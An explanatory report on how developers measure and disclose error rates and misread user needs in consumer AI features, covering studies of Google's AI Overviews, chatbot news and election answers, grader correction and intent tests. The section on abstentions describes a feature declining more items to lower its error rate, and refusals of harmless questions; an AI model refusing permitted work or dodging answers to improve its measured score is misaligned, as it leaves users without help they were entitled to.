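# Disclosing error rates and misread user needs in consumer AI products

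## What is being disclosed

Chatbots, AI answers in search engines and phone assistants all make some mistakes, and their developers often acknowledge this in one general sentence. Google prints "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" under each of its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, ChatGPT carries such a warning on screen, while Grok, the chatbot on X, has one only in its terms of service. A developer that discloses an error rate goes further by measuring how often a feature fails and publishing the figure. A feature is one function of a product as users encounter it, and an error rate is the share of a stated set of outputs that contain an error of a stated kind.

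A general warning applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help users choose which ones to check. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, notes that the same standard wording often appears across many types of response. Apple put a "may contain errors" label in the settings for its notification summaries. Joe Steel objected in *Notifications Need Real Work, Not False Summaries* (2025) that the label gave no error rate and no hint of which inputs most often lead to errors.

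Most people already know that generative AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Respondents tended to dislike phrases such as "AI can make mistakes". When invited to ask questions, some wanted to know how often AI is wrong and which kinds of answers are more reliable.

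A disclosure that users could act on would cover how often the feature fails, on which tasks, for whom, and with what consequence. Tasks matter because reliability varies widely between them. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) cites a case in which, on scientific topics with a broad consensus, only 0.6% of the academic references ChatGPT supplied were fabricated, but warns that rates vary significantly by topic. Users matter because vague or conflicting prompts can make false output more likely. Errors also differ in consequence. One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025) records an Apple summary that turned an order of $4.27 into one of $427. Unlike a misplaced comma, that error is material, meaning that it could change what a reasonable user believes or does.

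### Three kinds of failure

The example here is a phone assistant with two features. The assistant and all its figures are invented. The first feature summarizes incoming messages and emails in a line or two on the lock screen. The second estimates each evening whether the user is stressed, based on typing patterns, phone use and heart rate from a paired watch. If it estimates that the user is stressed, the assistant shows a flag and offers to silence notifications.

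The most obvious failure of a message-summary feature is a wrong output. For example, a colleague writes that Thursday's meeting has moved from 3 p.m. to 2 p.m., the summary says 3 p.m., and the user arrives an hour late. Anyone who compares the message with the summary can see the mistake. Apple's summaries, the nearest real counterpart, have failed in the same way. One attributed to the BBC a false report that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple then turned the feature off for news and entertainment apps and later restored it in iOS 26 without explaining much about what had changed, as 9to5Mac reported. Error rates from before and after the change would have shown whether the summaries had become more accurate.

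An intent mismatch is an output that fails to serve what the user meant or needed, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a family group chat receives twelve messages in an afternoon. Eleven are about holiday photos, and one is from the user's daughter, who needs a lift home at five instead of six. The summary reads "Family shares holiday photos", which is true but leaves out the message the user needed. Kelley and colleagues list "non-responsive results" alongside hallucinations among the mistakes of generative AI, and some of their respondents described irrelevant results and misread prompts. Message summaries are produced without a prompt, and The Decoder observed that Apple's appear on lock screens without anyone asking for them. The developer can therefore learn what users needed only by studying users.

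The third failure is an error in an inferred user state, meaning a product's estimate of its user's condition, such as stress, sleep, mood or age. For example, a user spends a calm evening cooking dinner and sending quick replies to friends, but their watch records a raised heart rate and the product flags stress. No message or document can settle whether the flag is right, because it is a claim about the user's condition. The feature also fails, less visibly, when it doesn't flag stress during an evening that the user found stressful.

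A developer who combines all of this into one "accuracy" figure loses important information, because fixing one failure can worsen another. The summary feature could nearly eliminate wrong outputs by writing only safe generalities ("Several messages from family"), but its intent mismatches would then rise sharply.

### What a rate has to state

To interpret an error rate, readers need to know what the developer counted as a failure and out of what total. They also need the product version and the test date, since developers often replace models and instructions. For the invented assistant, a complete statement might be "Of 1,000 summaries that version 2.0 produced between 1 and 14 September 2026, 40 contained a material error." The claim "Our summaries are 96% accurate" describes the same test but omits the number of summaries, the version, the dates and the kind of error counted.

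A real test shows how much hangs on these details. The startup Oumi examined AI Overviews for The New York Times, whose article also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and ran the test again in February 2026. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the answers to the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February, under Gemini 3. That makes the February error rate 9%. But Oumi also checked whether the web pages that each overview cited supported its claims, and from the same February test a writer could truthfully report any of these figures:

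| What counts as a failure | Out of | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to the question is wrong | All overviews assessed | 9% |
| The answer is wrong, or the cited sources do not support every claim | All overviews assessed | 61% |
| The cited sources do not fully support the answer | Correct overviews | 56% |
| The cited sources do not support the claim | Individual claims | 33% |

The last three rows concern ungrounded answers, meaning answers that their cited sources do not fully support, whether or not they are true. In the first row, Oumi graded correctness only on the question asked, so an overview that gave the right year for an event but added a false detail about it still counted as correct.

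The date of an error rate matters as much as its definition, because a single undated figure doesn't show change over time. Between October and February, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, while the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56%.

Definitions of "hallucination" differ. Shao uses the word for plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. Oumi uses it for any claim that the material supplied to the model does not support, so a true statement can be a hallucination by Oumi's definition but not by Shao's. A published "hallucination rate" means little unless the developer says which definition it used. Error rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a 2026 Forum AI study of four leading chatbots, nearly 36%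 of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when bias and poor choice of sources also counted.

The error rate for inferred states can look very different depending on the denominator. Suppose the maker of the invented assistant checks 1,000 evenings, of which users describe 900 as calm and 100 as stressful. The assistant shows stress flags on 170 evenings, 90 of them calm. It has wrongly flagged 10% of calm evenings, which sounds tolerable, but 53% of its flags are wrong, which is the figure that matters to a user looking at one.

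### The model and the feature

Developers usually publish test results for the model, the trained system that generates text. The feature people use combines the model with written instructions, search tools, filters and an interface, each of which can raise or lower the error rate.

A model's error rate can differ widely from that of a feature built on it. In Google's own analysis, Gemini 3 working alone produced incorrect information 28% of the time, while Oumi measured 9% for AI Overviews. Google attributes the difference to AI Overviews drawing on the search engine before it generates an answer. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different testers and may not involve the same version of the model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that search was probably running a less capable version of Gemini 3. Digital Today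 also pointed out that a single service may use different models for different queries, in which case there is no single model error rate to compare with the feature's.

A strong model may still do badly in a particular feature, such as one that requires it to summarize forty messages in one line.

AI companies have made the same distinction in their defence. In 2024, after journalists tested election answers through developer interfaces, representatives of Meta and Google replied that the consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on voter information, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Their point was fair, but it also means that a company cannot offer a model's benchmark score as evidence about its chatbot.

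Common Sense Media's *Google Search* tested the feature itself. Researchers ran more than 2,600 interactions with Google's AI search features as deployed between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old with content filters on. Readers can therefore tell which product and which users the results cover.

### Where disclosure can appear

The most visible place for disclosure is the product itself, where a notice (the short warning or figure that users see) has room for perhaps a sentence. Apple sets its summaries in italics with a special symbol, and its set-up screen warned that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", as iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reported.

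Public documentation, usually a model card or system card, has room for the full result. In these cards, developers describe a model's or system's uses, test results and limits. Terms of use are also public, but few people would look there for guidance. Microsoft's terms for Copilot, its AI assistant, describe the software as being for entertainment purposes only and advise against relying on it for important decisions. TechSpot pointed out the contrast with Microsoft's promotion of Copilot as central to Windows and to its business software.

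Instructions supplied with the product can state the conditions under which a figure holds. The invented assistant's instructions might explain that the stress estimate assumes the watch is worn all day, and that exercise can trigger a false flag. A report to a regulator can include raw test data and complaints that the company would never publish, though users may never see the report. Advertising gives developers the most reason to pick a flattering figure. Before making a factual claim such as "96% accurate", an advertiser must have evidence for it, known as substantiation.

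### The dispute over figures

People who favour publishing error rates argue that buyers cannot judge reliability without them, a situation economists call a "market for lemons". Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market of this kind. Participants worked through three tasks of ten rounds each, and in every round they could hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about the systems, people used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were, and they learned little from experience. Showing an accuracy score beside each system steered people away from the poor ones, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems.

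This is good evidence that a simple figure can help people choose, but only under favorable conditions. The systems had fixed accuracies and participants knew how far to trust the label, neither of which is true of real products. More information did not fully solve the problem either, since participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to it.

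One objection to disclosure is its cost. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust*, 84% of an expert panel agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, a much lighter requirement than disclosing error rates, but Amit Shah of Instalily.ai disagreed, arguing that such rules would overburden smaller businesses and bury important notices under trivial ones. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) also warns of compliance costs that discourage small firms, though it is criticizing the patchwork of state AI laws in general. Neither estimates the cost of measuring and publishing an error rate.

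Even requiring a general warning has been contentious. New York's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2026 to require a notice that AI output "may be inaccurate", without an error rate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November, objecting that it would cover artistic work not meant to be factual and might infringe free-speech protections.

The other objection is that a figure misleads when people use a product in ways the test did not cover. Google raised this objection to Oumi's result. A spokesperson told The Deep View, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that the study used one AI to grade another, on an old, error-filled benchmark that "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The benchmark, SimpleQA, does favour hard cases. According to The Decoder, SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed,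 and designed it for models without internet access.

Oumi replied that it had checked its AI graders by hand, although the sample it describes contained only 25 overviews. It also said that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on Google's own corrected version of the benchmark. That second point largely resolves the problem of the faulty answer key, but not the complaint that ordinary people search for other things, so 9% shouldn't be taken as the error rate of everyday searches. Google is far better placed than any outsider to measure that rate, because it has the record of what people search for.

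## Counting wrong outputs

To measure the error rate in ordinary use, a developer has to sample ordinary use. The developer of the invented phone assistant picks its 1,000 summaries at random from the test fortnight in September 2026, with at most one per user, so that a dozen of the errors can't all come from one chaotic group chat. Users have to agree before anyone reads their messages, and those who agree may use their phones differently from those who refuse, so the developer should publish the share who agreed.

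Outside testers usually write their own questions or borrow a benchmark, and either way the questions tend to be hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, but it included only questions that at least one of several leading models got wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, put voters' questions to six chatbots in ten US states. It chose the states partly for recent rule changes and court cases, and warns against reading the results as typical of the country. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of answers about the news by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, came closer to ordinary use because it took its 30 core questions from real audience searches and ignored difficulty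 when choosing them.

### What counts as one error

Errors can be counted per claim, per answer or per session. If each answer contains eight claims and 1% of claims are wrong, nearly 8% of answers contain an error, assuming errors are independent. It makes sense to count a lock-screen summary as a whole, because the user takes it in at a glance. Counting per session may suit a chatbot better, since a mistake it corrects two messages later may do no harm.

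The materiality test, "could change what a reasonable user believes or does", is too loose for several graders to apply consistently, so the assistant's developer turns it into a written rule with examples. A wrong time, place, amount or name is material, as is a reversed meaning ("can come" for "can't come"), but clumsy wording is not. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) lists kinds of hallucination that the rule should also cover, including misattribution and the conflation of separate facts. Both are easy to miss in a summary of a group chat because every fragment does appear somewhere in the messages. The developer counts an omission that leaves every statement true separately, as an intent mismatch.

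Moving the line between minor and material errors can change the error rate more than switching to a new model would. The EBU asked journalists to separate "some issues" from "significant issues", which for accuracy meant errors that could materially mislead the reader. They found a significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of any size in 81%. In the voting test, de la Fuente and colleagues graded 6% of English answers to ordinary voters' questions as inaccurate and another 6% as outdated. A further 16% got the main point right but left out something that could lose a voter their ballot, such as a required step. A headline writer could truthfully report an error rate of 6%, 12% or 29% (the three categories add up to 28% here because of rounding).

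### Reference answers

Summaries are one of the easier features to test because graders can check them against the original message. Graders should note the message's essential facts before they see the summary, since a fluent summary may influence how they read the original.

Answers to questions about the world are harder to grade. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The New York Times, in a story the Miami Herald carried, dated the opening to 11 May 1986 using a newspaper report from the next day. The Wikipedia page that Google cited gave both years, so a grader who relied on it could have marked either answer correct.

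Reference answers also go out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and mail-ballot procedures change with every election cycle. The EBU told its journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later developments wouldn't count against the answer.

Even careful test writers produce many bad items. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of close variants and kept 251 families after checking that people could solve them. An audit then removed 115 of those because of ambiguous questions, faulty reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. A developer that skips such an audit will count some good outputs as errors and miss some real errors.

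### Grading, and correcting for the grader

For the invented assistant, two people grade each of the 1,000 summaries independently, and a third settles disagreements. They find a material error in 40 summaries. Human graders also make mistakes. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual people answered correctly only 91% of the time, and the researchers attributed every wrong answer to the person rather than the question. The EBU hid the assistants' names from its graders, an easy precaution against grading by reputation.

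Hand grading costs too much to repeat for every release, so a developer will usually want a model to do most of it. The developer then needs to know the model's sensitivity, which is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of error-free outputs it leaves unflagged. (The same measures apply to the assistant's stress flag.) The developer can estimate both rates by running the AI grader over the 1,000 summaries that people have already graded. Suppose it flags 32 of the 40 bad summaries and 29 of the 960 good ones. Its sensitivity is then 80% and its specificity is 97%.

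The developer now runs the AI grader over a much larger batch, and it flags 6% of the summaries. That 6% mixes real errors with false alarms. If the true error rate is *p*, the two parts add up like this:

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

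With the assistant's figures, the corrected error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. About 39 of every 1,000 summaries have a material error. The grader catches 31 of them, misses 8 and wrongly flags 29 good summaries. Nearly half of its flags are wrong, despite its 97% specificity, because good summaries far outnumber bad ones.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the two estimates that go into it, and when errors are rare, specificity matters most. From the 960 good summaries, the developer can only place the grader's specificity between roughly 95.7% and 97.9%, and over that range the corrected error rate runs from about 2% to 5%. So the large machine-graded batch leaves the developer no more certain of the error rate than the 1,000 summaries graded by hand. If specificity were 94%, false alarms alone could produce all of the flags.

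Published tests often check graders for false alarms but not for missed errors. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model as the grader and had another review the answers it had marked wrong. The second model judged only 3% of them potentially correct. That is good evidence against false alarms, but reviewing failed answers can't reveal wrong answers that the grader passed. In the EBU's quality check, project teams reviewed every significant issue that the journalists had reported, which also removes false alarms more readily than it finds missed errors. To estimate sensitivity, people have to grade a sample of the outputs that the grader didn't flag, and the sample must be large when errors are rare.

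### Abstentions

An abstention is an output in which the product declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Developers should count abstentions separately, because otherwise they can lower the error rate by making the feature decline more often. Suppose a cautious version of the assistant declined to summarize 100 of the 1,000 items and avoided 20 of the 40 errors. Its error rate among the summaries it wrote would fall from 4% to 2.2% (20 of 900). But 80 users would have lost a good summary, and the error rate doesn't reflect that loss. The developer should publish all three counts: 880 summaries without a material error, 20 with one, and 100 items declined.

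Testers disagree about how to count refusals. The EBU left them out, which hardly affected its result because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures because they thought no model should refuse such harmless questions. That lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on their strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. Either choice is defensible if the tester publishes the number of refusals, as both did. For the message summaries, an abstention does little harm because the user can open the message. Refusing to say when the polls close does more harm, though still less than giving a wrong closing time.

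### Uncertainty

Forty errors in 1,000 summaries is a rate of 4%, but another 1,000 summaries from the same fortnight might have contained 33 or 48. A 95% interval expresses this. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed rate *p* in *n* outputs, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

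( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

This gives an interval of 3.0% to 5.4% for the assistant, which accounts only for random sampling error. If the sample is biased, the grader is lenient or the definition of a wrong output is bad, the true rate can be well outside it.

Developers should also break the result down by task. In the invented test, the 40 errors fall like this:

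| Type of message | Summaries | With a material error | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one messages | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| Emails | 300 | 14 | 4.7% | 2.8% to 7.7% |
| Group chats | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 3.0% to 5.4% |

A user can act on this table by opening group chats and trusting the summaries of one-to-one messages a little more. Smaller categories have wider intervals, which limits how finely a developer can divide the data. In the voting test, each chatbot answered 150 ordinary questions in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave accurate and complete answers to 64% of them, with a Wilson interval of about 56% to 71%, so the small gap between it and Grok 4.3 (66%) doesn't show that either was better. GPT-5.5, at 89%, really was ahead. Language also made a large difference. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71%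 of all the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones.

Sometimes a group contains no errors at all, and a developer may be tempted to report 0%. Suppose that 60 of the 300 emails came from banks and that none of their summaries had a material error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

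(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 60 error-free summaries, the bound is 3/60, or 5%, which is above the assistant's overall error rate of 4%. The developer therefore has no good evidence that the assistant makes fewer errors on bank emails than on anything else. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 outputs with no errors.

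Kelly and colleagues had the same problem with a perfect score. Most of their models solved at least one question in every one of 136 families, given 16 tries at each. The team's usual method, which resamples the data to see how much the result varies, would have produced an interval of zero width, so they used the Wilson interval instead and reported 97.3% to 100%. The rule of three gives a slightly higher lower bound, 97.8%, because it is one-sided.

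### From one output to a day's use

People use a feature repeatedly, so an assistant whose summaries are free of material errors 96% of the time can still make one on most days. At 20 summaries a day and a 4% error rate, a user of this invented product meets 0.8 material errors a day on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%. The ends of the Wilson interval for the error rate give 45% and 67%.

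The assumption of independence is probably wrong, though. Suppose instead that everyone received 20 summaries a day and that every error fell on the quarter of users with the busiest group chats, in 16% of their summaries. The overall error rate would still be 4%. The chance of an error on a given day would drop to 24% averaged over all users, but it would be 97% for that quarter. A developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by sampling several days from each of a few hundred users.

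Kelly and colleagues measured how much consistency differs from single-try accuracy. Each family of questions in their test contains four variants of one easy task, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. They asked each model every question six times and calculated the probability that four tries at each variant, 16 answers in all, would all be right. A model that answers a question correctly five times in six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its chance of four right answers is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers exclude the wrong one.

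The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when every answer had to be right. This stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

Even so, the strict scores are much higher than they would be if errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so independent errors would have given it a strict score of about 70% (0.978 to the 16th power). It scored 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking again can expose the erratic mistakes, but a model will repeat the stable ones. The models had no search tools or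 product instructions, so these percentages don't apply to any particular feature. A developer could easily copy the method by having the assistant summarize the same messages several times.

### Two headline figures: 9% and 45%

Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, which The New York Times published in April 2026, and the EBU and BBC review of October 2025 are the best-known public measurements of this kind. The first found 9% of answers wrong and the second found a significant issue in 45%, but neither test shows that AI Overviews are five times as reliable as chatbots.

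Oumi automated nearly all of its evaluation. Its software ran each SimpleQA question as a Google search, captured the AI Overview and collected the passages it linked to. One AI model judged whether the answer was right, and another, Oumi's HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence. Oumi identifies the first model as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, which matters because correcting for the model's grading errors requires knowing which one it was.

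The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources, so a user could check them, fell from 54% in October to 40% in February, calculated from Oumi's figures for correct and ungrounded answers. The share of all answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that were fully supported fell from 63% to 44%.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
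|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |
| Correct but ungrounded | 31% | 51% |
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Oumi puts the last figure at 39%, and rounding alone could explain the difference. Google could accurately advertise the improvement in the first row while the third row got worse.

Google objects that SimpleQA has wrong reference answers and untypical questions. These objections apply to the 9% figure, but much less to the change between October and February, because Oumi used the same questions in both rounds. Sampling error is also a minor concern, because the margin of error would be less than one percentage point either way if Oumi assessed all 4,326 searches.

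Google's spokesperson didn't mention that Oumi compared each claim only with the exact passage a citation pointed to, so someone who read the whole page might sometimes find support for a claim counted as ungrounded. Oumi also dropped any overview whose citations it couldn't trace to a passage, and those may differ from the rest. Oumi checked 25 overviews by hand and found no false positives from HallOumi++, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 12%.

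The Miami Herald story also multiplies the error rate by Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions and that every search produces an AI Overview, but Oumi's software had to repeat searches that returned no overview.

The EBU and BBC instead had 271 journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU published the results on 21 October 2025. It refers to more than 3,000 answers, but its headline figures are based on the 2,709 answers to the core questions. Of those, 45% had at least one significant issue. Problems with sourcing were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%), and some answers could have more than one.

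| | Oumi | EBU and BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Google's AI Overviews | Free versions of four chatbots |
| Questions | Hard factual questions from a benchmark | 30 news questions from audience searches |
| Answers collected | October 2025 and February 2026 | 24 May to 10 June 2025 |
| Grader | AI models | Journalists |
| Headline failure | The answer to the question is wrong | A significant issue on any of five criteria |
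| Headline rate | 9% (February) | 45% |

The closest match to Oumi's 9% is the EBU's 20% for accuracy, but Oumi graded only the answer to the question, while the EBU's journalists graded the whole response. For sourcing, Oumi's figure is the higher one. It found 56% of correct overviews ungrounded, because one unsupported claim was enough to count. The journalists counted only significant sourcing failures and arrived at 31%. AI Overviews can therefore look better or worse than chatbots, depending on which pair of figures is compared.

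The 45% also averages rates that varied widely between assistants and between questions. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers and the other three assistants in about 34%. The rates varied just as much by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Because there were only 30 questions, a different set could have changed the 45% by more than one would expect from the number of answers.

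One comparison within the project is fairly reliable. BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of answers in an earlier BBC round, published in February 2025, and in 37% in the second round. Some of that improvement may come from easier questions, because the question list for the larger study had to be set further ahead and so probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Its published figures describe products from mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, so they can't be taken as the error rate of a chatbot in late 2026.

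### Testing through the developer interface

Researchers often query a model through its developer interface, which lets a program send questions automatically, rather than through the public app. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for five of their six chatbots in June 2026. They turned on web search and used the models each company offered free to consumers, to match what a voter would see as closely as they could. Meta had no comparable interface, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, and the researchers warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the rest.

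They also concede the main objection, that a developer interface may lack the consumer product's election safeguards. Their results could overstate the errors of a chatbot that sends voters to an official site, or understate those of one whose consumer version runs with a lower search budget. The test doesn't show which happened, but it does measure how often the models failed under stated conditions, which is useful to anyone building a voter-information service on them.

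When Meta raised this objection to the 2024 test of election answers, it had put the same questions to Meta AI, its consumer chatbot. It said the "majority" of responses directed users to official sources, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, but did not say how many of the remaining responses were wrong. A company that has run the questions through its own product can count the wrong answers and publish the number alongside the questions.

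## Testing whether people get what they asked for and need

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to pay by credit card at the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the customer's checking account. This empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. The chatbot did what the customer asked, and a grader looking for false statements would find none.

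A request can go wrong because the user leaves out something the product needs to know, because the product ignores something the user said, or because the product gives the right answer among several wrong ones and the user picks a wrong one. A test that compares written requests with outputs catches only ignored instructions. Testers need conversations and, eventually, real people to catch the other two problems.

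### Rewording the request

A narrow but precise test checks whether a model's answers change when the request changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, ask a model a set of related questions with numerical answers, word each question in several ways and repeat every version many times. They divide the variance of the answers into three parts: intent sensitivity, which is due to differences in what the user wants; articulation sensitivity, which is due to wording; and residual uncertainty, which remains when the model receives the same prompt again.

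Let *v* be an answer divided by the standard deviation of all the answers, *I* the intent and *p* the prompt. With E for an average and Var for a variance:

intent sensitivity = Var( E[*v* | *I*] )

articulation sensitivity = E( Var( E[*v* | *p*] | *I* ) )

residual uncertainty = E( Var( *v* | *p* ) )

Intent sensitivity is how much the average answer varies between intents. Articulation sensitivity is how much the average answer varies between wordings of the same intent. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the total variance 1, so the three parts add up to 1.

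Suppose a model estimates walking times for two distances, with two wordings of each question and two answers to each wording:

| Distance | Wording | Answers (minutes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mile | "How long is a one-mile walk?" | 13, 19 | 16 |
| One mile | "Got a mile to go on foot, when will I be there?" | 21, 27 | 24 |
| A mile and a half | "How long is a 1.5-mile walk?" | 23, 29 | 26 |
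| A mile and a half | "Got 1.5 miles to go on foot, when will I be there?" | 31, 37 | 34 |

The answers average 20 minutes for one mile and 30 for a mile and a half. Both averages are 5 minutes from the overall average of 25, which gives a variance of 5², or 25. Each wording's average is 4 minutes from the average for its distance, which adds 16, and each answer is 3 minutes from the average for its wording, which adds 9. The total variance is 50, so intent sensitivity is 50%, articulation sensitivity 32% and residual uncertainty 18%.

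Kunievsky and Evans also combine the results into one index. They take intent's share of the variance that the prompt explains, here 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.32), or 0.61. The index is the harmonic mean of that share and intent sensitivity, which is 2 × 0.61 × 0.50 / (0.61 + 0.50), or 0.55. A model scores well only if its answers change with the user's purpose and change little with the phrasing.

The three shares measure consistency, not correctness. If the model added an hour to every answer in the table, all eight answers would be absurd, but the shares wouldn't change. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge this with the example of a model trained on economic data from 2020 that answers questions about 2023 consistently but wrongly. The shares also depend on which questions the tester picks. Replacing the mile and a half with ten miles would probably raise intent sensitivity a lot without any improvement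 in the model. The method can compare models on the same questions, but a developer shouldn't publish the result as a feature's error rate.

Writing several prompts that mean exactly the same thing is hard, so Kunievsky and Evans translated each English prompt through a chain of very different languages and back into English. This changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning. They used GPT-4.1 to filter out paraphrases whose meaning had shifted, then kept a varied set of ten. The questions asked for rough estimates about transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics and social planning. Each question came in 12 versions with different values, such as a different income in a tax question. Five models gave nearly 1.8 million answers in total.

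In the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, intent explained about 20% of the variance. In Llama 3.3 70B and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, it explained about half. (B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) Size wasn't decisive, since the 12B Gemma came close to the 70B Llama. The larger models also reacted more to wording. The small ones looked steadier mainly because their answers were mostly noise and didn't closely follow anything in the prompt. Wording mattered most in questions about social planning. Kunievsky and Evans add that phrasing often goes with dialect or education, so a feature sensitive to phrasing may serve some groups worse than others.

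The newest models may have largely overcome this problem, at least in medicine. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) concluded that the style in which patients describe their complaint does not change the diagnosis, after 115,200 calls to eight models. The main result comes from five of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. But every message gave the patient's age band, sex, complaint and history of the illness in separate fields, and real people often leave out some of that information.

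### Checking each part of the request

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) tests whether an answer meets every condition in a request. The paper uses "intent hallucination" for an answer that omits part of the request or responds to something the user never wrote. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, it included Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal but sailed for Spain. They call that answer factually accurate, although Magellan died before completing the voyage.

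In their method, a model breaks the request into constraints, each a single thing that the answer must do. Place, time, subject and action are mandatory constraints, qualifiers and quantities are important ones, and anything else is optional. The model marks each constraint as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share that the answer met:

score = 10 × (total weight of constraints met) / (total weight of all constraints)

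Suppose mandatory constraints have a weight of 3 and important ones a weight of 2. The explorer request has three mandatory constraints (explorers, around the world, from Spain) and one important constraint (three names), for a total weight of 11. An answer that fails only the Spain constraint scores 10 × 8/11, or 7.3. That score looks good even though the user can't rely on the list, so the share of answers that meet every constraint is a better figure to publish.

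Hao and colleagues wrote 20,068 problems and tested seven models on a sample. When asked for lists of facts, GPT-4o met every constraint 49% of the time, and the best model, Llama 3 70B, did so 57% of the time. Other tasks depended on several texts, one of which the researchers had deleted. The models should have pointed out the missing text, but none responded perfectly more than 29% of the time on any of these tasks, and some invented the missing article.

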